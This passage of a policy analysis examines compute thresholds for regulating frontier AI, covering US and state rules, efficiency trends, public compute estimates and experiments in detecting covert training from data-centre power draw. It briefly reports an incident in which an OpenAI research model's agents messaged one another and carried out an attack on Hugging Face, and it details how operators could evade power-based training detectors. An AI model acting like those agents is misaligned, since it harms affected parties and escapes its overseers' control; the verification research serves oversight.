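In September 2024 the department proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

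The proposal counted fine-tuning as training. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data centre and raised the minimum network speed between them. The department expected zero to 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would have been about 333 hours each, a small burden for companies of this size.

A six-month look-ahead could have been useful in 2026. If the rule had been in force and OpenAI had planned a covered run for the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to file a notice by 15 April, about six weeks before it first noticed its agents messaging one another. The notice would not have revealed how the agents would behave, though.

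The rule was still a proposal on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had written that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". By public estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, the month after the reporting duty ended. The survey therefore probably collected more plans than results.

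Critics also doubted the rule's legal basis. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its traditional purpose of increasing the production and supply of goods. The department replied, in effect, that the Act explicitly allows it to collect information for studies of the defence industry, and that the military needs to know which models are reliable. This is a reasonable defence of a survey but a weaker basis for a permanent safety regime, which would be more legally secure if Congress wrote it into law.

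### Where 10^26 survives

California and New York kept the 10^26 figure in their laws. It also appears in a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, and in the FRONTIER Act. CSIS describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most state bills.

But the state laws use the threshold differently. In California, it determines which companies have duties such as reporting incidents, but those companies do not have to give the state their compute figures or announce training runs in advance. The state laws also lack the earlier reporting duty for clusters, since they apply only to developers. The US therefore no longer gets most of the information the threshold was meant to produce.

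### The case for a compute threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds value them mainly because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, while most other evidence about a model's abilities comes later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument and proposes using thresholds to trigger audits and risk assessments before training begins.

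Compute is also hard to do without. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a developer is easiest to notice during training. The chips come from a very concentrated supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory.

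More compute also tends to produce more capable models, because developers can use it to train larger models on more data. The relationship is loose, but a threshold only has to be good enough to decide which developers to question further. It can exempt universities and small companies while covering a few developers that do perhaps one or two frontier runs a year.

A threshold used in this way is a first filter, not a measure of danger. The 2023 order did not restrict companies that passed 10^26 operations, but it required them to report their test results, which are much better evidence of danger than compute. Many objections to thresholds apply most strongly to laws that rely on compute alone.

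### How quickly training gets cheaper

Developers keep reaching the same capability with less compute by improving data, model designs and training methods. To measure this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and looks for newer models that match an older one's score with less compute.

Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After t months, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require:

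compute needed = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

The compute needed to match Grok 3's original abilities would fall to 10^25 operations when 2^(t/8) = 10, so t = 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 26.6 months. Counting from Grok 3's release in February 2025, that would be around the beginning of May 2027. Any developer could then match those abilities with a tenth of the compute that brings a model under California's law.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites roughly two to six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a more recent estimate of about six. Barnett's literature review finds estimates from three to 60 times a year.

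| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Halving time | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 2.8 (the assumption above) | 8 months | 27 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

Some evidence supports the slow end. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. But the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and the tests were fairly easy.

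Scale may explain why this estimate is so low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. If the paper is right, developers with small budgets benefit less from new methods than a single halving time suggests.

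Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The company then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. Its first run used around half of the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to pre-train GPT-3, so the larger run would have used only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below both the American and European thresholds.

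Progress may also have accelerated at the largest developers. OpenAI recently published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms are one possible cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests another, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Outsiders can't easily distinguish between these explanations without knowing how much compute each model used. Confidential compute reports would help officials do so, which is a good reason to collect the figures even if the reporting threshold is imperfect.

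### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the training compute of the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in about 17 months. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so a fixed threshold could soon cover many more models.

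People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it are often worried about different things. Those worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, should want the threshold to fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute, while those worried about unfamiliar abilities at the frontier should want it to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs.

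No single threshold can serve both aims for long, and a fixed one gradually stops serving either. If the thresholds for the two aims both started at 10^26 in February 2025, then by February 2027, under the eight-month assumption, the first would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 and the second would rise to 2.5 × 10^27, or 200 times the first.

### Post-training, inference and distillation

Even if a law counts post-training compute, as California's does, a small amount of it can add a lot of ability. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still be below the American threshold of 10^26 after typical fine-tuning.

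Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, illustrate the limits of compute thresholds. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Newer models don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI, short of time, scaled up post-training on a smaller model. A threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the drop was probably temporary, but missing one generation can matter a great deal to a regulator.

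Inference is a bigger gap because the laws do not count it at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found none that attached a duty to inference compute. A model can often solve harder problems with more time to reason or more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would score the same as one trained with 10^26 if it used ten times as much inference compute. But nobody has settled on the right weights, and after a model is released, customers often decide how long it runs.

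Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require a large cluster. If so, the 2023 order's forgotten requirement that owners report clusters powerful enough for training could be useful again, because it applied even to clusters used mainly for inference.

Distillation passes a larger model's ability on to a smaller one without repeating most of the original training. The EU does not count that original training toward the smaller model's compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have explicitly covered distilled models if their training cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped this clause because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.

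The threshold still has some value here, because somebody usually has to train the larger model first. If that model is above the threshold, officials have a chance to learn about a dangerous ability before it spreads to smaller models, after which it is much harder to track.

Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The evidence supports this criticism when a fixed threshold is used alone, but it does not show that governments would be better off without advance notice of the largest training runs.

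### Alternatives to a fixed number

The main alternatives each fix some of these problems.

| Basis of the threshold | Known before training ends? | Catches a capable model that was cheap to train? | Catches a small model distilled by a large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Regularly updated compute | Yes | Only if officials lower the threshold enough | Only if officials lower the threshold enough |
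| Pretraining loss | Partly | Yes, except for ability added later | Partly |
| Capability tests | Partly | Yes, if the tests cover the ability | Yes, if the tests cover the ability |
| Company spending | Yes | Not if the developer is small | Yes |

Updating the compute threshold is the smallest change. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to do this regularly. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes a now-defunct export rule from January 2025 that also had an adjustable threshold for models. CSIS argues that legislators should keep thresholds adjustable as AI develops. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold as training runs grew, but they could not lower it to cover capable models trained with less compute. The EU's power to designate smaller models avoids part of this problem.

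OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. But loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text, and OpenAI used its own code, which other developers presumably can't use for a direct comparison.

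Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, already calls for classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies can then voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline or the criteria are too narrow.

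Tests also come late and can themselves be dangerous. A regulator that waited for the results of the test behind the Hugging Face attack would have learned about the model only after the damage. This is a strong argument for using both compute thresholds and tests. Compute would determine which developers must give notice and prepare for tests, and the results would determine their further duties.

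Thresholds based on company spending would cover a large developer's experiments and small models as well as its largest training run. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors were aiming at cases like DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model with a reported cost of only about $6 million. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already combine compute with tests of company size.

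Spending is easier to audit than capability, but a fixed sum buys more training each year. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this means $5 million would buy nine times as much effective training after one year. Magic's $4 million run would already fall below the Michigan bill's limit for a single model. A spending threshold would therefore work best for finding large organisations whose many activities deserve attention, with capability tests to identify the occasional small developer that builds an unusually capable model.

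### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Some proposed international agreements would ban training runs above a compute threshold. In the version Barnett analyses, states would also gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let other states verify that they comply. Running existing models would remain legal.

A badly placed threshold matters more in a ban than in a reporting rule. A treaty threshold that is too high lets a state train a dangerous model without breaking the agreement, whereas the same mistake in a reporting rule means that officials miss a report. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the treaty's threshold as training such models took less compute, and the treaty would then cover more clusters, including smaller ones.

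Koopmanschap and Barten examined policies from eight treaty proposals to see which would still work at lower compute thresholds. They expect states to remain able to monitor known sites and track new chips, because only a few companies make the chips and their key components. Finding hidden sites gets much harder, since a small cluster fits in an ordinary building. Training spread over many sites could also weaken monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers or intelligence agencies look for signs of such training.

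Barnett's regime would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient, to keep the threshold effective. States might verify compliance by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This monitoring would be far more intrusive than a quarterly compute report, and secret government projects would be especially hard to rule out. Monitoring researchers would also do little good once AI systems could do the research themselves.

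## Public estimates of how much compute frontier models used

The US government stopped asking developers for compute figures in January 2025, and the EU collects its figures through a confidential platform. Most other people who want to know how much compute a frontier model used rely on Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the data, 1,102 of these are "notable", a label Epoch AI gives to widely used and record-setting systems, among others.

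### How Epoch AI makes an estimate

If a developer publishes a model's total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's size and training data, and falls back on the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the hardware method for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI had said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for a day. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, which gives a V100 a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and that they reached 30% of that speed:

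2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI disclosed the type of chip and the training time, and Epoch AI had to assume the other inputs to its compute estimate. The number format used in training can affect an estimate more than utilisation does. MedBERT's developers did not report the number format for their medical language model or say whether they had used the chip's faster circuits, and this missing information could change the estimate fourfold.

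Frontier developers seldom publish even the number of chip-days used in training, so Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute, plots their scores on each benchmark against that compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. The curve gives the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Epoch AI repeats this over many benchmarks and checks that the estimate stays similar when it leaves some results out. In a study of compute trends in China, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

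A model can also score well on benchmarks because its developer had better methods. If those methods use compute three times as efficiently as the methods behind the comparison models, the compute estimate will be about three times too high. Epoch AI tries to compare only models of similar efficiency. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

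### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives examples of the evidence behind each label. The last column applies the intervals to an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Margin | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer states how many chips it used and for how long | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
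| Likely | 10 times | A detailed leak, an engineer on a podcast, the size of a data centre | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | The compute of other models with similar abilities | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

The Speculative range includes both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 30% chance that the model falls below the EU threshold and a 28% chance that it exceeds the US one. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

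Even good information does not always establish whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold. Our World in Data's example of a "Confident" estimate is a developer that discloses using 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The model is above the EU threshold but could be on either side of the American one.

The highest estimate on record is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but its announcement does not give the inputs. An H100 running at 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the training would have taken about 27 million chip-days, or roughly 300,000 H100s for 90 days. If the estimate qualifies as Confident, the true figure is between 3.1 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^27, well above both thresholds.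 If it is Speculative, the range starts at 3 × 10^25, and even this model might not have crossed the American threshold.

### How little developers publish

About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that no developer has published a compute figure for any model on Our World in Data's timeline of leading models. Outsiders don't have even a crude estimate for almost every model on the timeline from the past year.

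Gaps in the database can mislead anyone who reads it as a ranking. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic may be absent only because outsiders know so little about its training runs.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers by academic researchers, also lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also added questions and companies, so the fall may overstate how much any one company changed.

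### The case for publishing the number

Bachler and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. Progress in AI comes partly from more compute and partly from what they call know-how, meaning better algorithms and better use of the same hardware. More compute requires chips from a handful of factories and electricity that local grids may not have, and new plants and grid connections can take years. Know-how isn't limited in this way, so if it is behind most of the progress, governments could have much less time to react.

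They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. Growth from better machines was far less limited than growth from people working longer hours, since there are only 24 hours in a day.

Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 20 times the training compute. If its developer used 10 times as much compute, better methods account for the remaining factor of two, and if it used only twice as much, they account for a factor of 10. Outsiders can't currently tell these cases apart. The ratio of two Speculative estimates with independent errors could be wrong by a factor of about 130. Estimates from benchmark scores don't help because they already assume how good the methods were.

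Companies could also disclose their training compute quickly. Ritchie points out that they already have to know the figure for regulatory reporting, whereas a public system for reporting security incidents will take time to build.

One objection to disclosing a model's training compute is trade secrecy. A competitor that knew the figure and could test the model's abilities would learn roughly how efficient the developer's methods were. The public wants to know this too, so a company can't fully inform the public without also informing its competitors. Publishing each figure six months late would be a fair compromise, since competitors would get older information and researchers could still follow the trend.

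A commenter on Ritchie's article doubted that companies would count operations the same way, and noted that an operation on an older chip is not worth the same as one on the newest hardware. The objection has some merit. Epoch AI treats 16-bit and 32-bit operations as equal. Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, and others count it as two. Our World in Data describes the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while Epoch AI's own documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column. But these differences are mostly small next to a factor of 30, and a company could explain its rules in a paragraph. Consistent counting across each company's own models is also more important for separating compute from know-how than a method shared by all companies.

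The doubt about post-training is harder to answer because a single total would not show how much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has come from. Companies could publish pretraining and post-training compute separately, but those figures would not show how much each stage improved the model.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, on 22 November 2026. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

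Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token and averaging the results gives the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22.

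METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which gives their figure of seven times faster. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which shows that pretraining was not improving much. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A list of compute totals could not have revealed this, because it would not show what OpenAI gained from its compute.

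The record does not show why loss began to fall faster. In gw's account, OpenAI also had spare compute for scaling up once it had fixed its pretraining problems, so training compute should have jumped at about the same time. If compute stayed on its earlier trend, better methods are the more likely explanation. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would do much to settle the question, but only OpenAI can draw it accurately.

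The acceleration itself also calls for caution. The steeper line covers less than a year of models. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes those two models harder to compare. That change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the break by itself.

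Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain why two capability indexes stayed on trend when loss did not. The note's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

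Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Within two weeks, two companies had released data they had long treated as secret, which makes it harder to argue that a compute total is too sensitive to publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had reported on Anthropic a month earlier, on 5 November, with much better access than any outside estimator has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use.

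METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup was 1.4 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made.

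METR had seen the internal figures, so it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Published totals would let others check that conclusion, and this is probably the best recent example of how such totals would be useful.

They would not identify the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of it, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts begun in 2024. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a serious alternative,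 and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Figures for the compute Anthropic used on reinforcement learning over time would help to test this explanation.

Readers can't weigh these explanations properly because Anthropic removed so much evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

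Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of which methods worked would be very useful to a competitor, but it applies much less to a single compute figure for a model already on sale. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### What data centres reveal

Outsiders can at least see the buildings. Satellite images can show how far construction has got and how much cooling equipment stands beside the halls, and some companies disclose how much power their sites can draw. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide for computing clusters links power to chips:

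peak power = power per chip × number of chips × overhead for other hardware × overhead for the building

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to account for the servers around the chips and, for 2025, by another 1.08 for cooling and other losses. Each chip therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site could run around 730,000 of them.

Researchers can estimate computing capacity even where companies publish little about their chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Its estimates are less certain for Anthropic, which rents nearly all its chips, and for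 Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, whose parent companies also use their chips for other things.

These figures all describe capacity. At 40% utilisation, the one-gigawatt site could exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute in about four days, or it could run models for customers all year and train nothing. A satellite image would look the same in both cases. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The power figures alone don't show how much of that capacity went to training, experiments or customers.

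Computing capacity is more useful for ruling out large training runs. A developer with access to only 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator could reasonably investigate other developers first. That conclusion depends on knowing about all of the developer's chips, including any it rents.

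## Experiments in detecting AI training from data centre power

A data centre's electricity use might show whether it is training a model or serving customers, which a satellite image can't. If someone other than the operator could tell the difference from a meter, a regulator could check a company's statement that a site was not training anything, rather than having to trust it. Researchers tested this idea in 2026, but only with simulated power data or on small numbers of real chips.

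### Why training has a rhythm

Large models train in steps. In each step, thousands of chips first process their share of the data, then exchange results so that every chip starts the next step from the same model. Processing the data typically takes 55–80% of each step. Power falls by around 30% during the exchange because the chips do less arithmetic. The cycle repeats about once a second.

The rhythm is visible across a whole site because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each rise and fall by 100 watts in step, the site's load swings by a megawatt. If they varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical swing would be only 100 × √10,000 watts, or 10 kilowatts. Inference is closer to the independent case, because requests arrive irregularly and the servers handle a constantly changing mix.

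But the training rhythm varies, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested link can slow a run by tens of percent for seconds to hours, so a detector tuned to a single frequency soon loses the signal.

### Following the rhythm at the meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the changing rhythm of a data centre's power draw, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The paper assumes that an outside verifier, such as a regulator, owns a meter on the site's power supply that the operator can't tamper with, and that the operator controls everything behind the meter.

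The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power pulses at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. It then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

score = (total signal strength along the path − total number of frequency steps jumped) / number of frames

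A training run leaves a strong signal whose frequency drifts slowly, so a path that follows it loses few points for jumps. Random fluctuations can also be strong, but they appear at unrelated frequencies, so a path that connects them loses points at every jump. The detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real AI data centre, so they simulated it. For training, they used an existing model based on published measurements. They wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. At each simulated site, one main job had 90% of the peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

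When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift. These rates are approximate because each test used only 200 simulated records of inference, so the 1% rate depends on the few records with the highest scores.

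The meter could be simple, but it would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), commercial electricity meters usually record only one figure every 15 minutes. The verifier would therefore probably have to install its own.

Real training may also be slower than the simulation assumed. Parshall analysed measurements from 16 H100 chips fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, and the chips' power draw pulsed about once every 10 seconds. The detector only searches for pulses that repeat at least every 3.3 seconds. A verifier could search for slower pulses, but would need longer frames.

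Operators can hide training from the detector, but doing so takes extra compute. In the hardest case that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. They measured the extra compute on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

A single five-minute window caught only about a quarter of these hidden runs, but a day contains 288 windows. To combine them, the researchers calculated how often inference alone would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. If that probability is p, the window contributes this much evidence:

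evidence = 1 / (2√p)

A score that inference would reach 1% of the time gives a value of 5, and one it would reach half the time gives about 0.7. The test multiplies these values across windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at the 1% level would be enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125.

In the hardest case, the test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Monitoring for longer would hardly have helped, because the evidence was not growing on average for nearly all of the runs it missed.

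### How many alarms would be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but most sites would presumably be honest. If a verifier watched 1,000 honest runs of inference and one hidden training run for a day, it could expect:

- 1 × 0.87 = 0.87 true alarms;
- 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm.

About 53% of alarms (1 / 1.87) would therefore be false. This share depends heavily on how common hidden training is and on the false-alarm rate. In the simulation, three of 2,000 honest runs set off an alarm, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%.

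| Hidden runs per 1,000 honest runs | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.87 | 1 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.44% | 0.87 | 4.4 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.7 | 1 | 10% |

This is good enough to decide where to send inspectors, since two visits for each hidden run found would be well worth making. It would be a poor basis for a fine, and a worse one for sanctions against another country.

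In practice, false alarms might also recur at the same sites, because the detector looks for a regular rhythm that other kinds of work can produce. A site that processes large batches of documents overnight might repeat similar steps for hours, and on one A100 chip the power-management system produced a pulse inside the search range. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. A verifier would need access to the site to make this list, and an operator could try to exploit the list.

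### How much computing a power reading leaves unexplained

Detecting a training run does not reveal its size, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a compute threshold. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined whether total energy use could be used to estimate it. Every operation uses energy, so the total limits how many operations could have taken place. But the limit is loose because some operations use much more energy than others. On an A100, the types of arithmetic they measured used from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference.

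They calculated the most undeclared computing that an energy reading could fail to rule out:

undeclared operations ≤ unexplained energy / energy per undeclared operation

Their main estimate assumes that the verifier can confirm that the declared work took place and which number format it used. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the energy cost of that work leaves room for undeclared computing equal to 90% of the chip's capacity, and uncertainty about its idle power leaves room for another 26%. The total, 116%, can exceed 100% because the chip can do some simpler operations twice as fast as the declared ones.

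This is an upper bound, and real operators may not be able to reach it. But in a direct test on the chips, undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check. If that held for a whole cluster, a regulator relying on energy readings alone could miss an entire training run above the American threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, has a capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, and 41% of that is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

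Extra checks would lower the bound. It would fall from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier reran the declared work on its own hardware, and to 0.059 if the verifier could also assume that any undeclared work resembled the language-model computations in the experiment and that the chip was never cold and idle. For the same cluster, the lowest bound is equivalent to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but more than four times the European one. However, rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chips were running, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can currently observe this. Without that information, the bound stays at about 1.

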